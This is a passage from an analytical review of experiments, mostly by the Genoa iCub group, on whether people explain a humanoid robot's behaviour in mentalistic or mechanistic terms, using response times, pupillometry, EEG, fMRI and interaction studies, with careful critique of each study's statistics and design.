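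This interpretation has some merit. People usually reach a judgement faster when it is the one they favour, as participants did with the human. If mechanistic descriptions of the robot had simply come to mind more easily, participants should have been faster to choose those too. They weren't, which suggests that mentalistic descriptions were more accessible than one would expect from the final answers.

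But equal response times could mean either that both descriptions come easily or that neither does, because a humanoid robot fits badly into either category. Comparing the robot with the human could help distinguish these explanations. If people took as long over both descriptions of the robot as over the mechanistic descriptions of the person, it would be more accurate to call the robot descriptions "equally awkward" than "equally available".

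Average response times for mentalistic and mechanistic descriptions can also be equal even if few participants respond equally fast to both. *Human vs Humanoid* reports that participants with a strong tendency to anthropomorphize accepted mentalistic descriptions faster. If other participants were faster with mechanistic ones, the two groups would cancel out in the average.

Finding no significant difference in response times is only weak evidence that the times are equal. To show that they are, researchers have to decide how small a difference would be negligible and collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Response times also include reading time, so a longer or clumsier sentence can create a difference or hide one.

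Another group's work suggests that people do process the two agents differently. In the six experiments of *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction*, participants used gaze and other directional cues to work out what an agent was looking at or about to do, and they were faster when the agent was human. However, that task measures mentalizing more than which stance people adopt.

### Explaining iCub with a busy memory

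The two stances might seem equally available only because people have time to correct a first impression. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour*, proposed that people interpret a robot's actions in mentalistic terms by default, because this is quick and takes little effort, and switch to a mechanistic interpretation if they have attention to spare. The failed prediction about need for cognition in the French study of the InStance Test was based on the same idea, but that study tested it only indirectly, through a correlation with a personality questionnaire. Here the researchers manipulated how much attention people had.

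In the first experiment, which added no extra load, 79 people read one description of each InStance story and then the other, and pressed a key to keep the first or change to the second. Changing took 155 milliseconds longer than keeping when the first description was mentalistic, but there was no significant difference when it was mechanistic. Changing from a mechanistic to a mentalistic description was 374 milliseconds faster than the reverse.

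Three further experiments, with 72 participants each, added a memory task. Participants memorised a grid of black and white squares before choosing between the two descriptions, and later judged whether a second grid was the same. Some grids were simple and others complex, but the difference in difficulty was modest. In a pretest, people recalled 81% of the simple grids and 71% of the complex ones. The experiments differed in when participants had to hold the grid in mind.

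| Order of events | Mentalistic choices faster by: simple grid | Mentalistic choices faster by: complex grid |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, story, choice, grid test | 69 ms (not significant) | 207 ms |
| Story, grid, choice, grid test | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| Grid, story, grid test, choice | 43 ms (not significant) | 403 ms |

The complex grids gave mentalistic choices an advantage only when participants had to remember the grid while looking at the photographs. In the last arrangement, participants had finished with the grid before they chose a description, so the memory load must have affected how they understood the story. Spatola and colleagues concluded that people form a mentalistic interpretation early and need spare attention to form a mechanistic one.

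This makes the inference from equal times in *Human vs Humanoid* less secure. With simple grids, times for the two kinds of explanation also did not differ significantly, but a difference emerged when the memory task became harder. Equal times may therefore result from a fast mentalistic reading followed by a slower correction. The simple-grid results also show that a null result does not rule out a real difference. In the first of the three arrangements, the 95% confidence interval ran from mentalistic choices being 211 milliseconds faster to 72 milliseconds slower, a range that includes an advantage as large as the one with complex grids.

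The case for a mentalistic default also has weak points. In the last arrangement, the effect was no longer significant when the researchers combined speed and choices in a single score. And the memory load hardly changed which explanation people chose. It made no significant difference in two of the experiments and shifted about 5% of choices toward the mentalistic sentence in the other. Spatola and colleagues had said in advance that they were interested in speed and not in choices, but the theory implies an effect on choices too. If people need attention to replace a mentalistic interpretation with a mechanistic one, those under memory load should replace it less often and so choose more mentalistic explanations.

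The response times are also hard to interpret because participants could not answer during the first three seconds after the descriptions appeared, and the researchers started timing only after that delay. If someone had already decided by then, their response time measured little more than how long they took to press a key. The experiments included no stories about a person or an ordinary appliance, so people may be quick to interpret any picture story with a character in mentalistic terms.

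### Pupils and the effort of choosing

If people tend to treat a humanoid robot as an agent but also know that it is a machine, the tendency and the knowledge might conflict. In *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, Marchesi and colleagues looked for signs of this conflict in people's pupil size. Pupils widen in dim light and during mental effort. In a classic 1964 experiment, they widened more when people worked on harder problems. In a more recent study of visual detection, cautious participants' pupils widened more when they decided against their usual tendency. By analogy, the pupils of someone who usually explains iCub mechanistically might widen more when something draws them toward a mentalistic explanation.

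Participants sat in front of the real iCub as it appeared to play solitaire on a laptop, occasionally turning toward a second screen that showed videos. In the humanlike condition, the robot reproduced a person's recorded eye and head movements, including their variability, while in the machine-like condition it repeated a single pattern. After each session, participants completed half of the InStance Test in another room with their chin on a rest. They heard the sentences through headphones because reading would have moved their eyes. To control for brightness, the researchers first showed a scrambled version of each picture, then calculated how much the pupil changed from that baseline while the participant listened to the sentences.

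The robot's behaviour had no visible effect on the average InStance score of the 34 people analysed, which was 43.80 after the machine-like session and 43.44 after the humanlike one. The researchers then classified each answer as mentalistic or mechanistic, depending on which side of 50 it fell, and excluded the 13 people with intermediate scores. The remaining 21 chose more mentalistic explanations after the humanlike behaviour and more mechanistic ones after the machine-like behaviour. The unchanged average deserves more weight, because this effect appears only after excluding more than a third of the participants and ignoring how far they moved the slider. The researchers suggested that the first session may have affected answers in the second and masked a real effect on the scores.

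The pupil analysis compared nine mechanistically inclined people (mean score 28.23) with 12 mentalistically inclined people (mean score 62.25). In the mechanistic group, pupils widened more when people chose the explanation that matched the behaviour they had just watched, which was mentalistic after the humanlike session and mechanistic after the machine-like one. In the mentalistic group, pupils tended to be wider for mentalistic choices whatever the robot had done, but this was not significant (p = 0.083).

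A conflict between stances explains only part of this pattern. Mechanistically inclined people who see iCub move like a human and choose a mentalistic explanation are going against their habit, so extra effort makes sense. But their pupils also widened when they watched machine-like behaviour and chose a mechanistic explanation, which matched both their habit and what they saw. Marchesi and colleagues proposed that these participants were working to take the robot's behaviour into account, while the mentalistic group paid less attention to it and kept to their first impression. This explanation fits the data better, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the results. They also suggested that the mentalistic group might have a lower need for cognition, which is the opposite of what the French study found.

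It is unclear whether the two groups differed. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other is not evidence of a difference, and the direct test for one was significant only when the researchers added back the 13 intermediate participants. They also grouped people by the same answers they then tried to predict, so they had not measured the "bias" before participants met the robot. Wider pupils indicate effort or arousal but not the cause, which could be weighing two stances, puzzling over an odd sentence or being amused by the idea of iCub as a gardener.

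People in the experiment also answered fastest when they placed the slider near either end and slowest when they left it near the middle. This helps explain the U-shaped ratings in the 2019 study and suggests that a middling answer usually reflects hesitation between the two explanations rather than a settled view that iCub is half machine and half agent. However, some of the difference in speed may be mechanical, since dragging a slider until it stops takes less care than placing it at a chosen point.

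## Brain activity and professional training

Brain recordings might be more specific than pupil size, because certain brain regions respond reliably when people think about what others believe and want. Most of the research on robots examines two of these regions: the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, and the right temporoparietal junction, above and behind the right ear. Neuroscientists had compared how these regions respond to people and to machines before the Genoa group began recording the brain activity of people who took the InStance Test.

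### Games against people and machines

Krach, Hegel and colleagues (2008), in *Can Machines Think?*, scanned 20 men with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen to estimate where the brain is active. The men played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates with the other or betrays him, with a computer, a pair of Lego arms that pressed buttons, a robot with a childlike face and body, and a man. Every partner's moves were random, but all the participants believed the partners were really playing. Activity in the two regions was lowest with the computer and rose with the Lego arms, then the childlike robot, then the man. Krach and colleagues concluded that the more human something looks, the more people build a model of its mind.

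The participants also had more fun with the more humanlike partners, so part of the rise may reflect how absorbed they were in the game. They cooperated about 40% of the time and took equally long to decide whichever partner they faced, so their play doesn't suggest that they predicted the partners in different ways.

In *How do we think machines think?*, Chaminade, Rosset and colleagues (2012) analysed brain scans from 18 men who played rock-paper-scissors against an experimenter, a small humanoid robot that supposedly ran an artificial intelligence program designed to win, and a computer that chose at random. Wins and losses followed the same script for all three opponents. The medial prefrontal cortex and right temporoparietal junction responded only to the human.

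This is surprising on Dennett's account, because an opponent that plays to win is the kind of thing people would take the intentional stance toward. But Chaminade and colleagues took Dennett to believe that no artificial intelligence can be intentional, however complex its computations. Dennett's own example of a chess computer clearly contradicts that reading.

Datteri, Chaminade and Romano (2022) point out in *Going Beyond the "Synthetic Method"* that, since the games were identical, the participants' beliefs about their opponents must explain the difference in brain activity. They also describe a later experiment in which people in a scanner chatted with a person or with a robotic head that the same person secretly controlled. The temporoparietal junction was again more active during conversations with the person than with the robot.

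Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, objected that such experiments usually compare a human who plays to win with a computer that follows simple rules or plays at random, so the brain may be responding either to the opponent being human or to the opponent having a strategy. To separate the two, they told 24 students that their four opponents in rock-paper-scissors would be a professional player, a person following a script, an intelligent program that analysed their strategy, and a program following a script. The opponents' moves were in fact all random.

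Playing against opponents with a strategy produced more activity than playing against scripted ones in the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, and two other regions that neuroscientists associate with mentalizing. Playing against humans produced more activity than playing against computers in a smaller area, which included the right temporoparietal junction. Activity therefore depended both on whether the opponent was human and on whether it had a strategy, and the second distinction is closer to what Dennett described.

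Players also have less reason to remember a scripted opponent's moves and look for patterns in them, so the extra activity could partly reflect harder thinking in general. Abu-Akel and colleagues could partly answer this objection because the same students also read stories about people with false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. The false-belief stories activated some of the same areas as the strategic opponents. It remains unclear why Chaminade's robot, which also supposedly had a strategy, produced no such response.

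A larger study gives reason to doubt that brain activity rises steadily from computer to human. Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond human-likeness*, scanned 42 people as they played rock-paper-scissors against a human, a humanoid robot, a more mechanical-looking robot with expressive eyes, and a computer. They found the predicted linear increase with human-likeness in several regions. But most of the effect came from the human opponent, and a linear trend can be significant even if the other three produce the same response. In comparisons across the whole brain, neither robot differed significantly from the computer. Average activity in the mentalizing regions was near or slightly below baseline for nearly every opponent, so the human differed mostly in producing a smaller drop, or none.

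### Brain activity before the first story

The Genoa group used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. EEG can time changes in brain activity much more precisely than fMRI, but it locates them only roughly. Researchers divide the signal into rhythms, grouped into frequency bands. In the group's work, the beta band runs from 12 to 27 cycles per second and the gamma band from 28 to 45, and "power" means the strength of a rhythm. The group was particularly interested in the default mode network, a set of connected brain regions that are most active when people rest and let their minds wander. This network overlaps with the regions involved in mentalizing.

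Bossi, Willemse and colleagues (2020), in *The human brain reveals resting state activity patterns*, asked whether brain activity at rest differs between people who explain iCub differently. According to IIT's announcement, *What is your attitude towards a humanoid robot?*, they tested 52 people. The researchers recorded participants' EEG while they relaxed, then had them choose between descriptions of iCub such as "iCub wants to draw something" and "iCub optimizes grip for small objects".

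Beta activity at rest differed between people who later leaned toward mentalistic explanations and those who leaned toward mechanistic ones. Bossi and colleagues considered the pattern similar to activity in the default mode network. Gamma activity during the decisions was also related to how people interpreted the robot.

Because the resting recording came first, the stories cannot have caused the difference in beta activity. But the difference may not be a lasting trait. Someone who arrives tired or bored may have different resting activity and may also answer the questions differently. Recording people at rest on one day and giving them the test weeks later would be a better test of whether it is a lasting trait.

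IIT said that the resting pattern can be used to predict a person's bias, but its announcement didn't say how often such predictions would be right. Two groups can differ clearly on average but overlap so much that the measurement is little use for predicting any one person's bias. Dividing people into mentalistic and mechanistic groups is also rather artificial if their scores have a single peak, as they did in 2019.

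### Roboticists and psychotherapists

If the resting pattern reflects how people habitually explain behaviour, it might differ between people whose work trains them to explain behaviour differently. *Type of Education Affects Individuals' Adoption of Intentional Stance Towards Robots* (Roselli, Navare and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 roboticists with a doctorate or studying for one and 17 psychotherapists who had finished their training or were still in it. The groups had spent a similar number of years in education. The researchers expected the therapists to have higher InStance scores and more beta and gamma power at rest.

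As predicted, the 14 therapists who completed the test scored higher, averaging 51.9 compared with 36.7 for the 12 roboticists who did (t(24) = −2.45, p = 0.02). The difference of about 15 points is large, but it is very uncertain with so few people, and the 95% interval ran from 1.4 to 28.1 points. If scores in both groups follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen therapist would outscore a randomly chosen roboticist about three times in four.

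To check whether the result was robust, the researchers simulated the comparison 10,000 times, using the averages and spreads they had observed. The difference was significant in 66% of the simulations. This adds little to the evidence, because the simulation assumes that the true difference is as large as the observed one. Any comparison with a p-value of 0.02 would give about the same percentage. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate its size, so a repeat with the same number of people would probably have a less than 66% chance of finding a significant difference.

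People with no experience of robots averaged 41.50 in the 2019 study, about five points above the roboticists and ten below the therapists. Most of the gap between the two professions therefore seems to come from unusually high scores among the therapists, rather than from knowledge of how robots work making people less inclined to explain them in mental terms. The comparison is rough, since the groups are small and the therapists and roboticists heard the sentences through earphones instead of reading them.

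Roselli and colleagues attributed the difference to education that promotes mentalizing, but they did not report measuring anyone's mentalizing ability. The therapists' training may have made them more inclined to look for motives, or people with that inclination may be more likely to become therapists. Therapists may also be more comfortable with psychological vocabulary. The roboticists worked at IIT, the institute that develops iCub. Some may have known the robot well, and calling it "curious" might have felt like a professional mistake.

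The groups also differed in sex and age. All 14 therapists in the score comparison were women, while nine of the 12 roboticists were men, and the therapists in the full sample were about six years older on average. The researchers ran additional analyses of sex and age for the article's supplement, but statistical adjustment can do little with groups this unbalanced. Comparing only women would leave 14 therapists and three roboticists, and there were no male therapists to compare with the nine male roboticists. The 2019 study found no relationship between InStance scores and gender or age, which makes them less likely explanations for the scores, but that finding does not extend to the EEG results.

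### A different brain rhythm

The EEG analysis included 15 roboticists and 16 therapists. All the therapists were women. The researchers compared the groups at every electrode and grouped neighbouring electrodes with sizeable differences into clusters. They then repeatedly shuffled the data to see how often chance alone produced clusters as strong as those observed. The therapists had more gamma power in a cluster of five electrodes at the right rear of the head (p = 0.03). Beta power did not differ significantly between the groups.

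If beta activity at rest goes with a tendency to explain iCub's behavior in mental terms, as Bossi's study suggested, two groups 15 points apart on the InStance Test should differ in beta. Roselli and colleagues found no such difference. They noted that Bossi's participants came from the general population and theirs were experts, but they did not explain why expertise would remove the link. They tested 31 people, which may have been too few to detect it.

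The gamma result does not replicate the earlier study either. Bossi and colleagues found their gamma effect while people were making decisions about iCub, whereas the therapists and roboticists were looking at a dot. The new effect is also statistically fragile, because the p-value is corrected for the number of electrodes but not for the testing of two frequency bands. A strict correction for both bands would require a value below 0.025. The researchers also reported no correlation between gamma power and InStance scores, so the result links gamma to profession but not directly to how people explained the robot's behavior.

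The researchers suggested that the signal might come from the right temporoparietal junction. The five electrodes are in roughly that part of the head, but one sits over the visual cortex, and a scalp electrode picks up activity from a wide area. Face and neck muscles also produce electrical activity at gamma frequencies. *Comparison of brain activity metrics in Chinese and Russian students* (2024) includes the same caution about its own beta and gamma results. Roselli and colleagues removed artifacts carefully, discarding an average of about 33 signal components per person, but some muscle activity may remain.

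According to *Intentional or Designed?* (2024), Parenti and colleagues have since linked a third candidate marker to the intentional stance toward robots: more synchronised activity between frontal and parietal areas in the theta band, which is slower than beta. The three studies therefore differ in the rhythm they identified or in when they recorded it. One of these markers would need to predict new people's scores before anyone builds the kind of robot Roselli and colleagues imagine, which adapts to its user's brain signals.

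### A lecture that raised students' scores

The year before, the group had published a study with seemingly opposite results. In *The role of prior exposure*, Roselli, Marchesi and colleagues (2023) gave Italian high-school students aged 18 or 19 a 45-minute lecture on how robots work and what people use them for. The lecture ended with two videos of the same scene, in which a person watches films with iCub. The first showed the scene as the person saw it, and the second revealed an experimenter in another room controlling the robot. The students completed half of the InStance Test before the lecture and the other half afterward.

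Scores rose by about seven points after students learned that iCub is "just a machine without a will of its own", although the researchers had expected them to fall. The increase was nearly the same for the 56 students from an art school as for the 78 from scientific and technical schools, and the two groups did not differ significantly overall. When the researchers left out the 41 students from a purely scientific school, the remaining 37, whose schooling had a technical component, scored higher than the art students.

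The published averages make it possible to work out how the omitted students answered:

| Type of school | Students | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 56 | 34.47 | 41.67 |
| Technical or scientific-technical | 37 | 39.77 | 53.86 |
| Purely scientific | 41 | about 30.6 | about 30.9 |

The students from the scientific school had the lowest scores and barely changed. This undermines the claim in the paper's summary that "scientific/technical education" makes people more likely to attribute intentionality to robots. The evidence for a difference between technical and art students is also weaker than the reported p < 0.0001 implies. The F value of 6.2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.015, and the researchers made this comparison only after the planned one had found nothing.

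No group took the test twice without a lecture, and the students answered different stories each time. If the second set of stories happened to favour mentalistic answers, scores would have risen anyway. But the scientific students' scores should then have risen too, unless the lecture lowered them by about the same amount.

Roselli and colleagues offered two explanations. One is the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. The other is that students who have just seen a person controlling iCub may explain its behaviour by what a hidden operator wants. They would be right to do so. If an operator makes iCub lean toward another player's cards, for example, "trying to cheat" is a good explanation.

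The researchers tested the second idea by comparing stories in which iCub is with people and stories in which it is alone. Scores rose for both, which they took as evidence against the idea. But an operator in another room could be controlling iCub in either kind of story, so this result does not rule the idea out.

### What might reconcile the two studies

A lecture and a doctorate provide different kinds of knowledge. A roboticist who sees iCub hand over a ball can readily think of a program that tracks hands. After a 45-minute lecture, a student may know that robots can do impressive things but not how, and so may expect more intelligent behaviour without being better able to explain it mechanistically. If so, scores would rise with a little knowledge, then fall as people learned much more. The technical students' scores fit the predicted rise, but the scientific students' scores do not.

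The studies may also not conflict. If the therapists' scores were high and the roboticists' close to normal, the first study provides little evidence about the effect of technical knowledge. The lecture study compares the same people before and after, but does not separate the effects of information about robots, a film of a lively iCub and the discovery of a human operator. In 2019, Marchesi and colleagues found no relationship between education and InStance scores, as one would expect if technical knowledge has little consistent effect.

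A better experiment would randomly assign students to a lecture about robots, the same lecture with the operator video, or a lecture on another topic. It would also vary which half of the test came first. If scores rose only after the lecture with the operator video, mere exposure would be an unlikely explanation.

### Reverse inference

Even a reliable brain marker would not show that someone is attributing a mind to iCub. That conclusion requires reverse inference, or reasoning from brain activity to the mental process behind it. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025) uses the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, to illustrate the problem. Pictures of frightened faces reliably activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention, so its activity does not show that a person is looking at a frightened face or feeling afraid.

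Bayes' rule makes the difficulty precise. The probability that people are mentalizing (M), given activity in some region (A), is:

P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) / P(A)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a region is active in 80% of tasks that involve mentalizing and 40% of those that do not. If the probability of mentalizing was 50% beforehand, seeing the activity raises it to 67%. If it was 20%, the activity raises it to 33%, so another cause is still more likely. Activity in a region, or a brain rhythm, is strong evidence of a mental process only if it rarely occurs without that process.

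The regions and rhythms in these studies do not meet that condition. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) notes that the medial prefrontal cortex is also involved in remembering one's life, imagining the future and thinking about oneself. Its activity does not always rise when people reason about others. *Distinct Neurocognitive Strategies for Comprehensions of Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ge and Han, 2008) found that activity in its lower part decreased when people worked out the reasoning of a human, but not of a computer. Beta activity is not specific to reasoning about others either. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* (Forster, Stephani and colleagues, 2025) linked it to biases in perception. According to *Sensorimotor Oscillations During a Reciprocal Touch Paradigm* (2018), it also increases after a finger movement, possibly because the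 brain is inhibiting further movement.

As *When fixing problems kills personal development* (2023) argues, rejecting every reverse inference would go too far. Researchers can strengthen one by checking whether a task activates the same areas, in the same people, as a task that clearly requires mentalizing, such as Abu-Akel's false-belief stories. This check is harder to apply to resting activity. Bossi's team recorded participants' beta activity before showing them the iCub stories, so the participants could not yet have been explaining the robot's behaviour in them. At most, the recording reflects a disposition that affected their later answers.

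That disposition could be a readiness to take the intentional stance, a taste for vivid sentences, or a habit of daydreaming about people. The EEG data cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the researchers identified the pattern by its relationship to the same questionnaire answers. If resting beta activity also predicted a preference for the livelier of two mechanistic explanations, it would not be specific to attributing mental states.

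## Robot behaviour and shared experience that change the stance

Researchers can change a robot's behaviour from one session to the next. If people take whichever stance works best, as Dennett supposed, they should give more mentalistic explanations of the same iCub when it behaves like an agent than when it behaves like an appliance. To test this, the Genoa group gave people half of the InStance Test before they spent a few minutes with the robot and the other half afterwards.

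### Watching films with iCub

The main study of this kind is *Belief in sharing the same phenomenological experience* (Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2022). After the first half of the test, each participant sat about 1.3 metres from iCub and watched three animal documentary clips with it, lasting just over four minutes in total. The researchers told Live Science that they chose this activity because friends and families often watch videos together, and that they avoided clips with human or robot characters to prevent bias.

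Some participants watched with a sociable iCub and others with a mechanical one. Marchesi and colleagues described both versions in detail when they repeated the study in Singapore:

| | Sociable iCub | Mechanical iCub |
|---|---|---|
| Before the films | Greeted the participant, introduced itself and asked their name | Described how it was calibrating itself |
| Voice | An actor's, edited to sound childlike | Text-to-speech |
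| Eyes | Found the participant's face and met their gaze | Cameras switched off |
| During the films | Sounds and movements expressing happiness, sadness or awe | Beeps and repetitive movements of the head, neck and torso |
| After the films | Said goodbye and invited the participant to fill in the questionnaires | No conversation |

An experimenter played recorded sentences for the sociable robot's side of the conversation, a Wizard of Oz setup. The robot's reactions to the films were programmed to start at the climax of each clip.

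The first two of the three original experiments used the sociable robot, and the third used the mechanical one. The first two differed only in which stories participants saw before the films and which they saw afterwards. This guarded against one half of the test simply attracting more mentalistic answers. The Singapore study repeated the second and third experiments, with these results:

| Place and robot | People | Score before | Score after | Change |
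|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, sociable | about 40 | 41.72 | 54.08 | +12.36 |
| Italy, mechanical | about 40 | 43.41 | 44.97 | +1.56 |
| Singapore, sociable | 52 | 42.77 | 48.62 | +5.85 |
| Singapore, mechanical | 40 | 43.89 | 43.01 | −0.88 |

Across both countries, scores rose significantly more with the sociable robot than with the mechanical one (F(1,168) = 12.5, p < 0.001). The sociable robot's advantage was 10.8 points in Italy (95% interval about 4 to 18) and 6.7 points in Singapore (about 0 to 13). These intervals are rough estimates based on a standard deviation of about 16 points for individual changes, inferred from the published statistics.

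Marchesi and colleagues concluded that the effect generalises across laboratories and continents. Its direction does seem to generalise, but the Singapore result would be only just significant by itself. They found no significant difference between the countries, but with samples of this size they could easily have missed a difference of several points.

The Singapore groups were also imperfectly matched. The researchers excluded 20 of the 72 people who met the sociable robot, mostly because its joints failed or it could not recognise faces behind masks, but nobody who met the mechanical one. The remaining people in the sociable group were about eight years younger on average than those in the mechanical group.

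Even so, this is much better evidence than the rise in students' scores after a lecture, which Roselli and colleagues measured without a comparison group. Here, the people who met the mechanical iCub also took both halves of the test and spent a few minutes beside a moving, noisy robot, but their average scores changed by less than two points. Practice with the test and familiarity with iCub therefore explain little of the other group's rise.

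The Italian participants' average answer rose by about an eighth of the slider's length, ending slightly past the midpoint. Live Science exaggerated this result when it reported that iCub had tricked people into thinking it was "self-aware". None of the 34 stories is about whether iCub is aware of itself.

### Which ingredient did the work?

The two robots behaved differently in almost every way, so it is unclear from the scores which difference mattered. The title of the 2022 paper attributes the effect to people's belief that they were sharing an experience with iCub. Abubshait, Belkaid and colleagues develop this idea in *Factors influencing the adoption of the intentional stance* (2024). They argue that some interactions create a bond with the robot, which may give people the impression that it is "like me" and therefore an intentional agent. They say this can happen with a shared goal,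 as in a joint task, or without one, as when people watch a film together.

But a participant's score could rise without any such bond. A robot that introduces itself and asks for someone's name already talks as if it had a point of view, so the greeting alone might have raised scores before the first film began. Participants may also have inferred from iCub's laugh at a funny scene that its software can recognise one. They might then think the robot capable of cheating at cards, which would make the mentalistic sentence in the card-game story more plausible. The inference would be wrong, since the laugh was programmed for that moment, but participants could make it without feeling close to the robot.

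The mechanical robot's behaviour may also have contributed to the gap between the groups. It talked about calibration, which is one of the explanations the InStance Test offers for iCub's behaviour, and hearing this may have made the mechanistic sentences more convincing to participants. If so, the mechanical robot kept scores down, and a quiet iCub that only sat and watched might have produced a small rise.

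Timing alone probably does not explain the effect. The researchers replaced the sociable robot's emotional sounds with beeps, so the mechanical robot apparently also made a noise at the important moments in the films, but scores did not rise.

An experiment with four groups could separate the effects of conversation and emotional reactions by giving each group an iCub that does both, only converses, only reacts, or does neither. A fifth group could watch with an iCub that laughs and gasps at the wrong moments. If that robot raised scores just as much as one that reacts at the right moments, people would be responding to humanlike noises rather than to a shared experience of the films.

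Other studies suggest that films are not essential. Navare, Kompatsiari and colleagues (2022), in *Task sharing with the humanoid robot iCub*, report that sharing a task with iCub also made people more inclined to take the intentional stance. Ciardo, in *The role of sensory motor information on agency attribution in human-robot interaction*, describes a way to study responsiveness more precisely. Participants tap out a melody with iCub while the experimenters vary how much the robot corrects its timing after a mismatch and how much it anticipates its partner's next tap. Unlike a greeting or a laugh, both can vary by degrees while the robot looks and sounds the same.

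### Wrong notes and endless loops

A robot's mistakes can also suggest an explanation for its behaviour. In *Effects of Erring Behavior in a Human-Robot Joint Musical Task* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2021), people played a melody with iCub, which made a mistake in 60% of the repetitions. For half the participants, the robot pressed a wrong key, as a human player might. For the other half, it stopped the melody and moved back and forth between two keys in an apparently endless loop. Participants took the InStance Test before and after playing.

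The mechanical errors lowered people's scores, whereas in the film study the mechanical robot left scores almost unchanged and the sociable one raised them. This may be because a robot that calibrates itself and beeps behaves much as people expect a robot to, so they learn little from it, while a robot stuck between two keys has visibly failed at its task.

Dennett's account can explain the difference between the two mistakes. Someone who takes the intentional stance toward iCub expects it to try to play the melody. A wrong note hardly disturbs that expectation, because an agent can want to play a tune and still miss a key. The observer can still predict that it will play the next note. But no sensible combination of beliefs and desires would lead a player to alternate between two keys indefinitely. The assumption that the program is stuck immediately explains this loop and predicts that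 it will continue.

However, the loop was also more disruptive than a wrong note, because the duet could not continue once iCub stopped playing the tune. Participants who experienced the loop may have become annoyed with iCub for repeatedly ruining the melody, and less willing to describe it generously. A fairer comparison would use two errors that disrupt the music equally. For example, iCub might lose its place and start again from the beginning, which interrupts the melody as much as a loop but is something a human player might do.

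### A nonverbal Turing test

*Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2022) describes a version of the Turing test without conversation. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In this study, participants worked in pairs, each seated beside an iCub, and both human and robot had to respond to signals by pressing buttons. Sometimes the other member of the pair controlled the robot's presses from another room, and sometimes a program did. According to CORDIS, participants had to judge whether the person or the program was in control.

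People's response times vary from one response to the next. The researchers gave the program response times that varied within the human range, although not in a fully humanlike pattern. Participants recognised the human controller more often than expected by chance, but did not reliably recognise the program.

People may still have been able to tell human control from the program to some extent, so the word "blurs" in the paper's title is apt. For example, if they answered "human" 60% of the time when a human was in control and 50% of the time when the program was (invented figures), their judgements of the program would be no better than chance, but they would still be picking up some difference between the two.

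The result also doesn't show that people ascribed beliefs to iCub, because they were judging where its button presses came from. A participant who answered "human" thought that a person in another room was pressing the buttons, so any beliefs the participant had in mind were that person's rather than iCub's.

The opposite answer, "program", would not have ruled out the intentional stance either. Someone could give that answer confidently and still predict the machine's behaviour by attributing desires and knowledge to it, as Dennett's chess player does.

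Variation in timing also has little to do with rationality. Adding humanlike delays to a doorbell would make it harder to tell whether a person was ringing it, without giving anyone a reason to attribute beliefs to the doorbell. The group's solitaire experiment supports this, since humanlike variation in iCub's eye and head movements made almost no difference to the average InStance score.

CORDIS nevertheless lists humanlike variation in timing among the project's "good hints for humanness". This description is fair, provided "humanness" means seeming to be controlled by a human.

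### Feeling in control of iCub's actions

The group has also studied whether people who see iCub as intentional experience its actions differently. Much of this work concerns the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling an action and its result. For example, people have this feeling when they turn on a light with a switch, but not when a timer turns it on.

When people press a key and hear a tone a moment later, they tend to perceive the two events as closer together in time than they were. Psychologists call this intentional binding, and many use it to measure agency indirectly, instead of asking people how much control they feel.

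In *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022) tested whether binding also occurs when iCub presses the key. Such binding would suggest a "vicarious" sense of agency, a feeling of control over somebody else's action. They tested 34 people and analysed data from 31. Participants watched a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds. In one part, they pressed a key whenever they liked and reported where the hand had been at that moment. In the other, they reported where the hand had been when iCub pressed a key.

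In some blocks of trials, a tone followed each press by 250 milliseconds, but not in others. People tended to report the presses too early in both cases, but less so when a tone followed, so the perceived time of the press shifted toward the tone. This happened with both the participants' own presses and iCub's.

The shift was small. Based on the paper's coefficients, it was about 19 milliseconds for people's own presses and 11 for iCub's, the latter being a quarter of the distance between two minute marks on the clock. The effect for people's own actions was nearly twice as large, but the difference narrowly missed significance (t = 1.91), so Roselli and colleagues described the two effects as comparable. The data fit a weaker feeling of control over the robot's actions at least as well as an equal one.

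Before the task, participants completed a questionnaire about how readily they attribute intentions to robots in general. Among the 30 people with usable answers, each extra point was associated with about 6 milliseconds more binding for iCub's presses (p = 0.03). The researchers suggested that attributing intentions to the robot strengthens the perceived link between its action and the tone.

This is a correlation in a sample of only 30 people, and the questionnaire was not the InStance Test. The p-value may also be too low, because the statistical model, as described in the paper, allowed for differences between people in how early they reported the presses but not in how strongly the tone affected them. If the strength of binding varies from person to person for other reasons, the sample provides less evidence about its link with the questionnaire than the calculation assumes.

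Roselli and colleagues proposed vicarious agency as an indirect measure of whether people attribute intentions to a robot. Later work from the same laboratory makes this much less plausible. In *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency toward artificial agents* (Roselli, Navare and colleagues, 2026), one group judged the timing of tones they had produced themselves. Another group judged the timing of tones that followed a button going down with no finger or robot pressing it. Binding appeared in both groups.

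Hardly anyone would explain a self-pressing button's movement by its desires, so if binding occurs with the button, binding with iCub is not evidence that people treated the robot as an agent. Some psychologists had already argued that binding reflects the perception that one event caused another, and binding with the button fits that view well. The correlation with the questionnaire could still be meaningful, but it would need another explanation. For example, people who find robots interesting might pay closer attention to what robots do.

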